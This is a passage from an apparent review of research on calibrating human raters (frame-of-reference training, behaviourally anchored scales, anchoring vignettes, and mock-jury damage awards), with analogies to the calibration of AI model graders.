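| Training | What raters receive | Closest counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Rater error | Descriptions of halo, leniency and other errors | A warning about bias in the prompt |
| Performance dimension | Definitions of the qualities to judge | Criteria without scored examples |
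| Behavioural observation | Practice in noticing and recording behaviour | An instruction to gather evidence before scoring |
| Frame of reference | Definitions, example performances, practice and expert scores | Criteria with scored examples and explanations |

Performance dimension training has had some success. In *An examination of the effects of rater training and individual prototypes*, trained raters were more accurate than untrained ones and made larger changes to their prototypes, the mental pictures against which they compared people. But written criteria can leave much for the rater to work out. In *Teaching raters to see*, Setnik, Park and colleagues (2026), who train people to assess conversations in medical education, warn that "a rubric does not do the seeing for you". *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance* found that a written list of benchmarks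 wasn't enough for some dog handlers, and suggests that they might need to discuss and see examples of each level. *Workplace-based assessment* suggests that training in how to use a form often disappoints because it ignores the theories of good performance that raters already hold.

One difference between people and models is that people can retain their training. In an experiment with Canadian military personnel, trainees still knew the material four months later. A model that learns from examples in a prompt doesn't retain them after the call ends, so every prompt must include them unless a developer trains the model's weights on them.

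People also commit to a rating before they hear the expert's. A prompt with scored examples normally skips that step, so it doesn't show the model how its own scores would have differed. A designer could add the step by recording the model's unaided scores for a few essays, then showing it those scores alongside the expert's.

The comparison between people and models is weakest for observation training. Raters in these experiments usually watch a video once and then work from memory and notes, so the training partly makes up for forgetting. A model grading an essay has the whole text available. It can still overlook things, but it may gain less from listing its evidence than people gain from better note-taking. But a model's reasoning can also include work that observation training doesn't teach, such as checking each step of a proof.

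### How large the effects are

Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared the effects of these four kinds of training on halo, leniency, rating accuracy and accuracy of observation across earlier experiments. Frame-of-reference training improved rating accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. If accuracy is normally distributed, a typical trained rater was more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters.

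*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the analysis with more than four times as many studies. It found a smaller average effect of frame-of-reference training, 0.50, which would put the typical trained rater ahead of about 69% of untrained ones. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, who quote both figures, report Roch and colleagues' suggestion that sample sizes, the number of effects and the choice of accuracy measure may explain the difference.

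The 1994 results for observation training are some evidence against the hypothesis that only anchors correct a scale. Its average effect on rating accuracy was 0.77, almost as large as that of frame-of-reference training in the same analysis. Its effect on the accuracy of observation itself was smaller, at 0.49. Few studies have tested this kind of training, and Rosales Sánchez and colleagues describe the results of one, by Hedge and Kavanagh, as inconclusive. Still, the 1994 results do not support the idea that closer attention to the evidence is useless.

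The relevance of these averages to scale calibration depends on how each study defined accuracy. Roch and colleagues found that frame-of-reference training most improved behavioural accuracy, which concerns the behaviour that raters observed, and Borman's differential accuracy. Borman's measure correlates a rater's scores with the expert scores separately for each quality, so one of the training's largest benefits is on a measure that can't detect a shifted scale.

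This result contradicts the simple scoring model, in which examples change the level and spread of scores but not their order. The likely reason is that frame-of-reference training defines the qualities being rated as well as supplying scores. If one rater thinks a blunt manager is showing leadership and another thinks the opposite, they will rank managers differently. Resolving this takes a shared definition, since no conversion between their scales can fix it.

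Individual experiments had different results on whether training improved the overall level of ratings. Stamoulis found that frame-of-reference training improved three of Cronbach's four components of accuracy, but not elevation, which concerns the overall level. Those raters may already have been at about the right level, or the training may have failed to correct it. In an experiment for the US Air Force, the overall level clearly improved.

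### Better observation without better scores

*The Effects of Rater Training and Practice and Feedback on the Accuracy* (Cesare and Dickinson, 1995) is the closest experiment in this literature to a comparison of anchors with chain-of-thought grading. In it, 99 students watched seven role-played appraisal interviews and rated the interviewers from 1 to 5 on problem analysis, problem solution and sensitivity. A third of the students had no real training, a third had frame-of-reference training, and the rest had frame-of-reference training plus "thinking aloud", in which an expert talked through the observations behind a rating. Students in this last group who did practice ratings also had to explain how they reached each one.

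Cesare and Dickinson measured observation separately from rating. The students used a checklist to mark which behaviours they had seen, and the researchers calculated d′, which measures how well someone distinguishes things that happened from things that didn't. It is zero for someone who is guessing and doesn't depend on how readily the person says yes.

| Training | Average score minus expert score | Observation (d′) |
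|---|---|---|
| None | +0.43 | 1.17 |
| Frame of reference | +0.18 | 1.18 |
| Frame of reference plus thinking aloud | +0.20 | 1.37 |

Frame-of-reference training removed more than half of the students' excess generosity, while thinking aloud didn't bring their scores any closer to the experts'. Of the two, only thinking aloud made the students better observers. This is roughly what the scoring model predicts if examples change a and b while closer attention reduces the random error e. A smaller e should also have improved the ordering of the interviewers, but the ordering showed no sign of improvement. When Cesare and Dickinson broke the scores down by person and quality, frame-of-reference training alone produced the most accurate ratings. They suggest that the expert's commentary may have overloaded the students.

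No group in this experiment heard the expert think aloud without also learning the standard, so the experiment can't show the effect of the reasoning alone. The correction was also uneven. Untrained students overrated one interviewer by 0.91 points and another by 0.73, and frame-of-reference training cut these errors to 0.36 and 0.13. But untrained students also overrated a third interviewer by 0.73, and trained students still overrated that interviewer by 0.70. A simple shift of the scale would have lowered all three ratings by the same amount.

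In the experiment with Canadian military personnel, training again affected observation and rating differently. Noonan and Sulsky (2001), in *Impact of frame-of-reference and behavioral observation training on alternative training effectiveness criteria*, randomly assigned participants to frame-of-reference training, to the same training plus observation training, or to a control group. Frame-of-reference training made ratings more accurate. Adding observation training improved participants' accuracy about behaviour but did not significantly improve their ratings further. *Frame of reference rater training issues* adds that frame-of-reference training alone increased the number of behaviours people recalled but not necessarily the quality of their recall, which improved when they also had observation training.

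Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested observation training on its own. The trained students' ratings barely changed, but the training hadn't worked. Their observation scores rose from 5.0 to 6.4 out of 10, while the untrained group's rose from 4.8 to 6.6, probably because everyone watched the same short film three times. We therefore can't tell how better observation would have affected the ratings.

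Together with the meta-analysis, these results suggest that observation training can help raters who have no shared standard but adds little once they have one. Attention still matters, as people in *An examination of the effects of rater training and individual prototypes* rated less accurately when they had to do another task at the same time.

### Which ingredient does the work

Frame-of-reference training combines definitions, examples, practice, discussion, expert scores and explanations, and any of these could produce the gain. This matters for model graders because some of these components are anchors and others, particularly discussion, are closer to deliberation.

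Hartog (1991), in *A systematic evaluation of the components of frame-of-reference training and their effects*, tried to separate the effects of the components by training 250 college students under six conditions that differed in which component was missing. Hartog attributes the training's best results to feedback, which gave students expert scores and the reasons for them, and to discussion among participants. Deliberation may therefore have helped, but these students had expert scores to discuss. The evidence is also fairly weak. Hartog assigned two whole classes to each condition, so differences between classes could look like effects of the training, and the components that mattered varied with the measure of accuracy.

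*Rater training*, a later experiment, criticizes earlier studies for their undemanding control groups and uses a stricter one. Repeated practice ratings made people more accurate, and feedback increased the effect. Instruction in how to rate accurately made raters agree more with each other but didn't make them more accurate than the control group. Agreement among raters therefore doesn't show that they are calibrated, since they can converge on the wrong scale. Similarly, a detailed rubric might make several model graders agree with each other while leaving them all more generous than the teachers.

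It is less obvious why practice should help without feedback, because the raters learn nothing about the experts' scores. Parducci's range-frequency theory offers one possible explanation. Raters see more of the range of performances as they practice, and if the experts' scale partly reflects that range, the raters' scores will move closer to the experts'.

Cesare and Dickinson found no such benefit from practice. They gave students zero, one or three practice trials, with feedback for the trained groups, and those with no practice were, if anything, slightly more accurate. But the trained students in the zero-practice condition had already seen a demonstration video with expert scores on all three qualities, so the practice trials tested only whether anchors beyond the first help. In that experiment, the extra anchors did not improve ratings, although three trials produced better observation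 than one.

*Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs* provides the most direct test of scores on their own. One of its control groups received numerical feedback on accuracy without any lecture about how to rate, which improved some types of accuracy. This is the closest human equivalent to giving a model scored examples and no other guidance. The result suggests that the numbers alone are useful, but it does not show that they help as much as the full training.

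### What changes in the rater

Psychologists usually explain frame-of-reference training in terms of schemas, the mental structures people use to organize what they know. A rater's schema for leadership might link "asks for the employee's views" with good leadership and "ignores objections" with bad. The training is supposed to replace each rater's own schema with a shared one.

Researchers first tried to test this by asking people to recall what they had seen and checking whether they listed behaviours belonging to the same quality together. The usual index is 1 for perfect clustering and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Gorman (2008), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness via Performance Schema Accuracy*, objects that this index reflects only the order in which people recall things and shows little about how they relate one behaviour to another.

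In *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy*, Gorman and Rentsch (2009) compared raters' schemas with an expert schema and found that trained raters' schemas were closer to it than those of control raters. People with more accurate schemas also gave more accurate ratings, even after allowing for their factual knowledge of the training material. This fits the idea that raters absorb a standard instead of memorizing a list of rules. But the link between schemas and ratings is a correlation, and because a good schema covers both what to look for and how much it is worth, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring convention.

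Other explanations have had less testing. Baret (2018), in *How Does Frame-of-Reference Training Increase Rater Accuracy?*, asked whether the training works by making raters more motivated or more confident. The results pointed instead to dispositional reasoning, the ability to work out how traits, behaviour and situations are related. The experiment had only 32 students, so this result is tentative. If it is right, part of the benefit comes from better reasoning about people, which a model might not gain from scored examples.

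Another way to see what training changes is to ask why scores differ from each other. Four experiments at three American universities, which together trained 302 students in a frame of reference and gave 169 a control session, used the same two test videos. One showed a weak performance and the other a strong one. The variation in scores broke down as follows, leaving out several small sources:

| Source of variation | Trained | Control |
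|---|---|---|
| Difference between the weak and strong performances | 55% | 34% |
| Raters differing over how far apart the two were | 13% | 23% |
| Remaining error | 26% | 39% |

Among trained raters, more of the variation came from the performances and less from the raters. The middle row is the most relevant to calibration because it corresponds to differences in b, the constant that determines how far apart a rater places better and worse work. A rater who misread one of the videos would also add to this row. Raters' general severity accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the trained group.

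The extra separation came from the scores for the weak performance. Trained and control raters scored the strong performance similarly, but control raters scored the weak one higher on five of the six ratings. Untrained raters may have missed faults that trained raters noticed, or they may have seen the faults but kept their scores near the top of the scale, while training led raters to use the lower part. Either effect would lower the scores for weak work alone. Cesare and Dickinson's results favour the second explanation, since their frame-of-reference group became less generous without becoming more observant, but they used different videos. The control students in the pooled experiments also never saw a practice video, so lack of practice may account for some of the gap.

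If training works by replacing raters' private standards with a shared one, raters with unusual standards should benefit most. Stamoulis tested this by comparing raters whose standards matched the norm with those whose standards didn't. Training improved accuracy overall, but the predicted difference between the groups did not appear. This counts against the simplest version of the shared-standard explanation.

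In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training and had them assess trainees who were suturing and tying knots. The training had no significant effect on reliability, agreement between raters or construct validity (whether scores track the skill they are meant to measure). Stamoulis's result gives little support to the explanation that surgeons already share a standard for knots. The choice of measures may partly explain the null result, because none of them would change if training lowered every surgeon's scores by the same amount.

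### Accuracy against the standard just taught

Most of these experiments measure accuracy as closeness to the scores of a few experts, and frame-of-reference training teaches raters the standard behind those scores. This gives trained raters an advantage over control raters, who have to guess the standard. A critic could fairly say that the training doesn't make anybody a better judge of performance. The experts can also be wrong. In the four pooled experiments, the target scores came from three graduate students with about three years' experience each.

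This objection is much weaker for scale calibration, because the aim is to match a particular group's convention. But the experiments still don't show that the trained scores are better in any wider sense, and a grader that learned from poor raters would reproduce their mistakes.

A more damaging possibility is that trainees learn only the typical score. If the target scores in training are mostly around 3, a rater could reduce the average error by giving more 3s, without learning which behaviour deserves them. This probably isn't the full explanation, because Roch and colleagues found that Borman's differential accuracy was among the measures that improved most, and moving every score towards 3 by the same proportion wouldn't raise it. None of the experiments described here ran the stronger two-panel test, which would train separate groups towards different expert standards.

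Some evidence doesn't depend on the standard taught in training. Gorman describes a 2002 experiment by Schleicher and colleagues with 122 assessors and 58 candidates at an assessment centre, where employers use exercises to judge people for jobs or promotion. Frame-of-reference training made the ratings more accurate and improved their criterion-related validity, which is how well they predict a separate measure such as performance at work.

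## Studies of rating scales with behavioural examples

Frame-of-reference training is expensive when an employer has hundreds of raters, so psychologists have also tried putting the shared standard on the rating form. A behaviourally anchored rating scale prints specific examples of behaviour beside its points, so raters can see these anchors while choosing a score. A prompt that describes each score level gives a model grader the same kind of anchors.

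### Building an anchored scale

Smith and Kendall introduced the method in 1963, in work on rating nurses. It has four steps:

1. People who know the job choose the qualities to rate and write down incidents, which are short examples of good, average and poor behaviour.
2. A second group receives the incidents in a jumble and sorts each one back under a quality. Smith and Kendall called this "retranslation", because translators check their work in a similar way. The designer drops any incident that the group can't place consistently.
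3. Judges score how good or bad each remaining incident is, and the designer drops those on which they disagree widely.
4. The designer prints the surviving incidents on the scale, each at its average score.

This takes a lot of material. In one project to develop scales for rating supervisors, 93 supervisors wrote 841 incidents over seven workshops.

Suppose a shop wants to rate its staff from 1 to 7 on handling complaints. It keeps an incident if at least 80% of the second group sort it under that quality and the judges' scores have a standard deviation below 1. Five invented incidents might fare as follows:

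| Incident | Sorted under "handling complaints" | Average score | Standard deviation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones a week later to check that the repair has held | 92% | 6.6 | 0.5 | Printed at 6.6 |
| Offers a refund without asking what went wrong | 88% | 4.4 | 1.8 | Dropped |
| Explains the returns policy correctly when asked | 84% | 4.1 | 0.7 | Printed at 4.1 |
| Tells the customer to write to head office | 95% | 1.7 | 0.6 | Printed at 1.7 |
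| Stays late to finish restocking | 15% | – | – | Dropped |

A manager who thinks an employee would do more than explain the policy, but wouldn't phone a week later, might give a 5. Each printed incident pairs a behaviour with a score, which shows managers the judges' scoring convention at three points on the scale. But the procedure has removed the quick refund, so the finished scale offers no direct help with it, even though managers will disagree about this kind of case.

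The rater also has to make an inference, because employees rarely do exactly what the form describes, so the anchors usually begin "could be expected to". Cesare and Dickinson gave all their raters a scale of this kind and warned them that an interviewer might happen to display one of the printed behaviours. They told the raters to judge how the interviewer would consistently behave rather than base a score on a single match.

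### Why the early comparisons disappointed

Researchers soon began comparing anchored scales with plainer ones. In *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* (1974), pairs of supervisors at two large hospitals rated 24 groups of nurses on a Smith and Kendall scale and on a simpler numerical one. Supervisors agreed slightly more, and were slightly more confident in their ratings, when they used the anchored scale, but not all the results favoured it. The anchored scale was developed at another workplace, so its anchors reflected that workplace's idea of a good nurse.

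*An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974) had a cleaner design. It compared anchored scales with scales for the same qualities without the anchors, and with a third set for qualities the researchers had chosen in advance. But it judged each format by how susceptible it was to rater biases, and the use of that kind of measure later became the main objection to this body of work.

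*The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* (Pulakos, 1984) cites reviews by Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis (1975) and Landy and Farr (1980), among others, for the conclusion that changing the scale had not been a particularly useful way to improve ratings. Landy and Farr even proposed a moratorium on research into rating formats, and few people worked on the subject afterwards.

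Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, think the verdict was premature. Most of the early studies judged a format by leniency and halo, on the assumption that lower, more varied ratings were more accurate. Later research found that these supposed errors are only weakly related to accuracy, and that the relationship is sometimes positive. If a team deserves an average of 5.5 out of 7, and a plain form produces 5.5 while an anchored form produces 4.5, a study of leniency will prefer the anchored form even though its ratings are a full point too low. Average ratings can show that the scale has shifted, but without a target score they can't show whether the shift was an improvement.

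Training research had better results partly because it more often compared ratings with expert scores. Hoffman and colleagues point to a few format studies that also used better measures and had favourable results. In one, Borman and colleagues (2001) tested computerized adaptive scales, in which raters repeatedly choose which of two behavioural statements fits the person better. These scales were more reliable, valid and accurate than either anchored or plain ones. Raters still used examples of behaviour but didn't have to turn what they saw into a number.

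The wording of a form can change the level of ratings. *Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters* tested whether the verbal labels on a scale's points cause ratings to cluster at the top. Typical sets of labels were more negative than people believed, which pushed raters towards the high end. Labels based on the real range of performance changed both the average and the skew of the ratings. So the old conclusion that format makes little difference can't always hold for the level of ratings, even if behavioural examples often failed to produce the improvements researchers wanted.

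### Anchored scales in job interviews

The evidence from structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, is more favourable. Taylor and Small (2002) pooled 19 studies of interviews about past behaviour. Interviewers' ratings correlated 0.35 with later job performance when they had anchored scales and 0.26 when they didn't. Agreement between interviewers was also slightly higher with anchored scales, at 0.77 compared with 0.73. These comparisons are between different studies, so the differences may arise partly because employers who write anchors also ask better questions. The correlations and agreement would also stay the same if anchored scales made every interviewer rate applicants a point higher.

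In an experiment by Maurer (2002) that bears more directly on calibration, anchored scales improved both accuracy and agreement, and job experts who used them did no better than people without that expertise. This suggests that the scales supplied some of the knowledge that experts would otherwise bring. Reilly and colleagues (2006) varied the number of anchors on a five-point scale and found that ratings were least susceptible to bias about disability when every point had an anchor. Anchoring only the top and bottom points gave less protection. Interviewers then have to work out what the middle of the scale looks like, even though two points can in principle fix a straight-line scale.

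Interviewers differ in severity even in structured interviews. Hartwell and Campion, in *Getting on the Same Page*, tried to correct this without examples, by telling interviewers how their average rating compared with everyone else's. The study covered more than 20,000 interviews by over 100 interviewers across more than four years. After the feedback, lenient and severe interviewers both moved towards the overall average, and the lenient ones moved further. Agreement and reliability rose after the first round, but later rounds had more mixed results, and the feedback seemed to lose some of its effect.

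Some of this movement would probably have happened anyway, since people with extreme averages tend to be less extreme the next time. The overall average is also only a proxy for the correct level, so a generous group of interviewers would converge on a standard that is too generous. Still, the result fits the scoring model from the theory section, because the interviewers learned something about the constant a that they could not have learned by thinking more about each applicant.

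Hartwell and Campion also used simulated data to examine how leniency and severity affect hiring. These errors changed which applicants were hired without affecting the validity of the ratings. An applicant with a lenient interviewer has an advantage over an equally good applicant with a less lenient one, and this effect would not show up in a study that reported only validity.

### Examples on the form compared with training

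Hoffman and colleagues tested whether a rating form could have the same effect as a training session. Their frame-of-reference scales define each quality and describe effective and ineffective performance. For interpersonal sensitivity, effective managers build rapport and attend to other people's thoughts and feelings, while ineffective ones are inattentive or alienate others. Unlike Smith and Kendall's anchors, these descriptions aren't attached to particular scores. Hoffman and colleagues chose this design because raters tend to treat a printed anchor as the only behaviour that earns that score, when it is just an example.

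In the laboratory, 151 students watched two videos of managers and rated them from 1 to 5 on five qualities. One randomly chosen group used the new scales, another used a standard form and received about 45 minutes of frame-of-reference training, and a control group used only the standard form. Every form included definitions and a checklist of behaviours, so the forms differed only in the examples. Lower numbers are better in every row except the last.

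| Measure of accuracy | Examples on the form | Training | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Differential elevation | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Stereotype accuracy | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Differential accuracy | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Borman's differential accuracy | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

On all five measures combined, the new scales and the training improved on the control condition by about the same amount, with no significant difference between them. But the individual measures show a difference that matters for calibration. The new scales helped most on Borman's measure, which ignores the level of the ratings. On elevation, which measures overall level, training reduced the error by 0.15 and the new scales reduced it by 0.08.

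The evidence that the examples improved the level is fairly weak. Hoffman and colleagues report all three differences in elevation as significant at p < 0.01, but they give a t value of 1.72 for the difference between the scales and the training, which would normally mean a p-value of about 0.09. Judging from the published averages and standard deviations, the scales' advantage over the control group is just as uncertain, at about 1.6 standard errors, while the training's advantage is about 3.4. The scales' improvement on Borman's measure is much clearer, at about 4.2 standard errors.

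We would expect this from examples without scores. Raters who read descriptions of good and bad behaviour learn what to look for, which helps them order the performances, but they can't learn from the descriptions whether a decent performance is a 3 or a 3.5. In the shop example, the equivalent would be printing the follow-up phone call and the referral to head office without their scores of 6.6 and 1.7.

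The same paper includes a field study of managers on an executive MBA course, whose supervisors and subordinates rated them from 1 to 5. The course used a standard form for 131 managers, then the new scales for the next 190. With the new scales, differences between qualities accounted for 31% of the variation in ratings, up from 19%, and error's share fell from 50% to 40%. Averaged over the seven qualities, ratings fell by only 0.05 points for supervisors and 0.08 for subordinates, and their spread grew by roughly 15%. The managers' true scores are unknown, and the two forms covered different people in different years, so the new scales may have slightly corrected inflated ratings, or the small drop may be a coincidence.

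Melchers and colleagues (2011) also compared frame-of-reference training with anchored scales, this time for interviewers. Hartwell and Campion list this paper among those that recommend both structure and training to reduce differences between interviewers.

### What training adds to an anchored form

Pulakos tested the same anchored form with and without rater training, which shows how much error remains when raters have only the printed anchors. The 144 students were randomly assigned to six groups of 24 and rated videos of managers dealing with a problem subordinate. Half used a seven-point scale with seven anchors for each quality. The other half used an observation form to record how many times each manager had shown each of 24 behaviours.

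Within each half, the trainer taught one group the standard by discussing what a manager who deserved a 7, a 5 or a 2 might do or, for the observation form, which behaviours were good, average or poor. A second group learned to observe by memorizing the list of behaviours and keeping a mental tally while watching. Both groups practised on two videos and heard the correct answers for their own form. The third group did an unrelated role-play exercise instead. The table gives the average distance from the expert answers, in different units for each column.

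| Training | Anchored scale | Observation form |
|---|---|---|
| In the standard | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| In observation | 1.17 | 0.20 |
| None | 1.36 | 0.41 |

Untrained raters had seven anchors for every quality but were still off by an average of 1.36 points on a seven-point scale. Training in the standard removed about a third of that error. Training had the same pattern of effects on Pulakos's other measure of accuracy, a correlation, so the trained raters' ordering improved and their ratings were closer to the experts'. No group used a form without anchors, so the experiment can't show how much the anchors had already helped.

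The second row shows that observation training also improved ratings on the anchored scale, by 0.19 points, which complicates a simple contrast between anchors and closer attention. But these students also received the correct scores for both practice videos on all five qualities, or ten scored examples, so the gain could come from better observation, the scores, or both. Students who learned the standard received the same ten scores and improved by 0.47 points, so scored practice can't explain all of their gain. They had also heard many more examples of what each level looks like, along with the reasons.

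On the observation form, learning to observe halved the error, but learning the standard made no difference. This makes sense because raters only record counts on the form, which doesn't require a scoring convention. The expert counts also ordered the managers almost exactly as the expert ratings did, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 across the five qualities. A grader that scores work by counting satisfied criteria does a similar task, so it may gain more from searching the work carefully than from seeing examples of what a 5 looks like.

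The untrained students in Cesare and Dickinson's experiment also rated too generously, even though their form had a behavioural anchor at every point of the scale. Frame-of-reference training removed more than half of this excess. In that training, the trainer read each anchor aloud and explained why it belonged at that level.

Printed anchors may help less than training because raters have to match the work to the anchor by themselves. Hoffman and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. The anchors can be so specific that nothing the rater saw resembles them, or two anchors at different points on the scale can both describe the same person. For example, a manager might make friendly small talk and then interrupt constantly. Raters can't tell from the form how to combine the two behaviours, but they can from a target score for a manager who did both.

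Raters can also misread a form without finding out. Someone who thinks ordinary politeness counts as "building rapport" can use the scale for years and remain too generous. If they rate a practice performance and then see the expert's score, they learn that they were too generous and roughly by how much. One scored performance may be enough, since extra practice trials didn't improve the ratings of Cesare and Dickinson's trained students, who had already seen a demonstration video with expert scores. However, none of these experiments separates the effect of feedback from that of explanation, so raters may benefit as much from hearing the reasons for a score as from seeing the score itself.

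The disappointing record of anchored forms is therefore better evidence about how level descriptions work for model graders than about how scored examples do. The grader still has to interpret a level description, whereas an essay shown with its mark fixes the score for one complete piece of work, with its strengths and weaknesses already weighed by the teacher.

### Correcting each rater afterwards

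Anchoring vignettes are examples that the researcher uses to correct the ratings later, so the rater doesn't have to learn anything from them. King and colleagues proposed the method in 2004 for surveys in which people rate themselves. Each respondent also rates a few fictional people, described in the same words to everyone, and the researcher records where the self-rating falls among those ratings.

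Suppose Rosa and Kenji rate their own mobility from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), and both answer 3. They then rate Maria, who needs a stick and tires after 200 metres, and Tom, who walks several kilometres a day without trouble.

| | Rates Maria | Rates Tom | Rates self | Corrected position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 (between Maria and Tom) |
| Kenji | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 (level with Maria) |

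With two vignettes there are five possible positions, from 1 (below Maria) to 5 (above Tom). Rosa and Kenji gave the same answer, but Kenji rates more generously, so Rosa appears to be more mobile. The correction isn't always this precise. Someone who gives Maria, Tom and themselves a 4 could belong at position 2, 3 or 4.

These corrections can reverse a conclusion. In the best-known application, King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. The Chinese respondents rated their own influence higher, but after the correction the Mexican respondents had the higher ratings.

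The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the vignettes. If Kenji is generous to strangers but strict about himself, the correction will place him too low. Vignette equivalence means everyone understands each vignette as describing the same level, apart from random error. This assumption would fail if Rosa pictured Maria on flat pavements and Kenji pictured her on steep hills.

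A designer could apply the same idea to graders by having the model and the teachers mark the same fixed essays, then using the two sets of marks to convert the model's other scores. In the scoring model, response consistency requires a and b to be the same for the fixed essays as for new ones. That could fail if the model recognizes a famous essay and marks it by reputation. Vignette equivalence requires the model and the teachers to perceive the same quality in each fixed essay, apart from random error. If the model consistently overlooks a flaw that the teachers penalize, the conversion will treat a misreading as a difference in scale and lower the scores of new essays that don't have the flaw.

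## Experiments on human deliberation and comparison cases

The vignette method corrects people's scales without asking them to think harder or talk to each other, whereas jurors are supposed to do both. American jurors who set punitive damages also face an extreme version of the calibration problem, because they must turn a judgment of someone's conduct into a sum of money on a scale with no maximum and no marked points. Psychologists and lawyers have used mock juries to study how deliberation affects these awards, and what happens when jurors learn what earlier juries awarded in similar cases.

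### Agreement about conduct, disagreement about dollars

Punitive damages are money that a defendant pays as punishment, on top of any compensation. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, gave personal injury cases to 899 people eligible for jury service. They collected judgements of how outrageous the defendant's actions were, how severe the punishment should be, and how many dollars the defendant should pay. People largely agreed about outrage and punishment, but their dollar awards were much more erratic. The awards remained erratic when the researchers combined individuals into "synthetic juries", whose members never met.

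Kahneman and colleagues describe this as familiar behaviour on unbounded magnitude scales, where people can answer with any number. Suppose Ana and Ben both think that a polluter behaved worse than a careless landlord, and both would award ten times as much against the polluter. Ana would award $1 million and $100,000, while Ben would award $50 million and $5 million. Ben's figures are 50 times as high as Ana's, but the ratio between the two cases is the same. In the scoring model, with awards on a logarithmic scale, they have the same b and a different a.

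If Ana and Ben each decided both cases, their awards would correlate perfectly. But a real jury usually decides only one case. If Ana hears the polluter's case and Ben hears the landlord's, the landlord pays five times as much for the lesser offence. As with lenient and severe interviewers, differences in scale lead to ranking errors when different people judge different cases. The same would happen if a company used one model to grade half its essays and a more generous model to grade the rest.

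Only part of the variation in awards came from private scales. The harm to the plaintiff and the size of the firm also had a pronounced effect on the dollar figures. Two equally outraged jurors might reasonably disagree about how much more a large firm should pay, and converting between their scales would not resolve that disagreement.

### What deliberation does to awards

If jurors' private scales differ at random, juries should be more predictable than individual jurors. If six jurors averaged their independent judgements, the standard deviation between juries would be about 41% of that between individuals. Jurors who talk first could do even better, because they can compare figures and notice when somebody's scale is unusual.

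*Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) studied mock juries and found that deliberation made dollar awards more erratic and unpredictable. Deliberation also raised the awards, an effect they call a severity shift. They attribute it to a "rhetorical asymmetry" in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one.

On a bounded scale of punishment severity, deliberation instead made high ratings higher and low ratings lower. In the scoring model, this looks like an increase in b, which spreads cases further apart, whereas the severity shift in dollars looks like an increase in a. Nobody deliberating knew what a correct award would be, so neither shift was aimed at one.

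These findings are part of a larger programme. *Punitive Damages*, a 2002 book by Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues, describes experiments with more than 600 mock juries and over 8,000 jury-eligible citizens. Feigenson's review of the book, *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, lists among its main findings that awards are larger and more variable when people deliberate and decide as juries. Some of the extra variability may result from the larger awards. If every award tripled, the standard deviation would triple too, but the relative differences between awards would stay the same.

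Some legal scholars don't expect deliberation to make awards more variable. Bavli and Mozer (2019), in *The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering*, cite numerous studies in which jurors' opinions before deliberation, or some combination of them, predicted the jury's award well. They also see reason for concern that juries' awards vary less at random than individual jurors' awards. The mock-jury experiments are good evidence that deliberation doesn't reliably align people's scales, but weaker evidence that it always pushes them further apart.

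In the book's experiments, the amount the plaintiff asked for influenced jurors' awards, while jurors tended to ignore the judge's instructions. A plaintiff's request is an anchor in the everyday sense, but it comes from somebody who wants a large award, so it conveys little about what juries normally do. Awards in earlier cases are a better candidate for an anchor.

### Telling jurors what earlier juries awarded

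Bavli and Mozer name a 1997 experiment by Saks and colleagues as the closest forerunner of their own. Saks and colleagues gave some mock jurors one of four kinds of information about awards for similar injuries: the average, the range that contained 80% of awards, both, or four example awards. Other jurors learned only about a legal cap on awards, and a control group received no guidance.

Bavli and Mozer report that the range, the range with the average, and the examples all made awards less variable and had little or no effect on their size. The cap did badly, sometimes making awards both larger and more variable. A cap, like a reference answer, marks the end of the scale but doesn't show where an ordinary case belongs.

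Bavli and Mozer tested what happens when the earlier awards are misleading. They ran two randomized online trials, with 5,458 and 2,521 participants. Each participant read one short case and decided one award without discussing it with anyone. In the punitive damages case, a car manufacturer had concealed an airbag defect and a driver suffered a brain injury. In the pain and suffering case, a company had dumped waste in a river and a young mother had terminal cancer.

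In the first trial, most participants also read that the judge had told them about awards in similar past cases, given as an average, a range, or a list of five. They were free to ignore this information. A pilot study with 400 people had shown what awards to expect without guidance. Bavli and Mozer used its results to build some lists centred on the typical award and others that were far too low, in narrow and wide versions.

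The table shows the lists for the punitive damages case and how the spread of awards changed. Spread here means disagreement between jurors about a single case, not variation in one grader's scores across many pieces of work. Bavli and Mozer measured it as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which were $100,000 and $3 million for jurors without guidance.

| Guidance | Five earlier awards | Spread compared with no guidance |
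|---|---|---|
| Typical, narrow | $500,000, $500,000, $1m, $1m, $1m | Smaller |
| Typical, wide | $10,000, $52,500, $1m, $5m, $10m | Larger |
| Too low, narrow | $50,000, $50,000, $100,000, $100,000, $100,000 | Smaller |
| Too low, wide | $1,000, $5,250, $100,000, $500,000, $1m | Smaller |

Jurors' awards seem to have reflected the variability of the earlier awards as well as their size. With typical awards, the spread was $4.4 million smaller among jurors who had narrow guidance than among those who had wide guidance. In the pain and suffering case, the difference was $8 million. The second trial used only lists, with less scattered awards, and the spread fell in every condition.

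Extreme awards were also rarer among people who saw earlier awards. In that group, 0.9% of punitive awards were at least $50 million, compared with 5.2% without guidance. For pain and suffering, 1.3% of awards were at least $100 million, compared with 4.1% without guidance.

### Spread and level move separately

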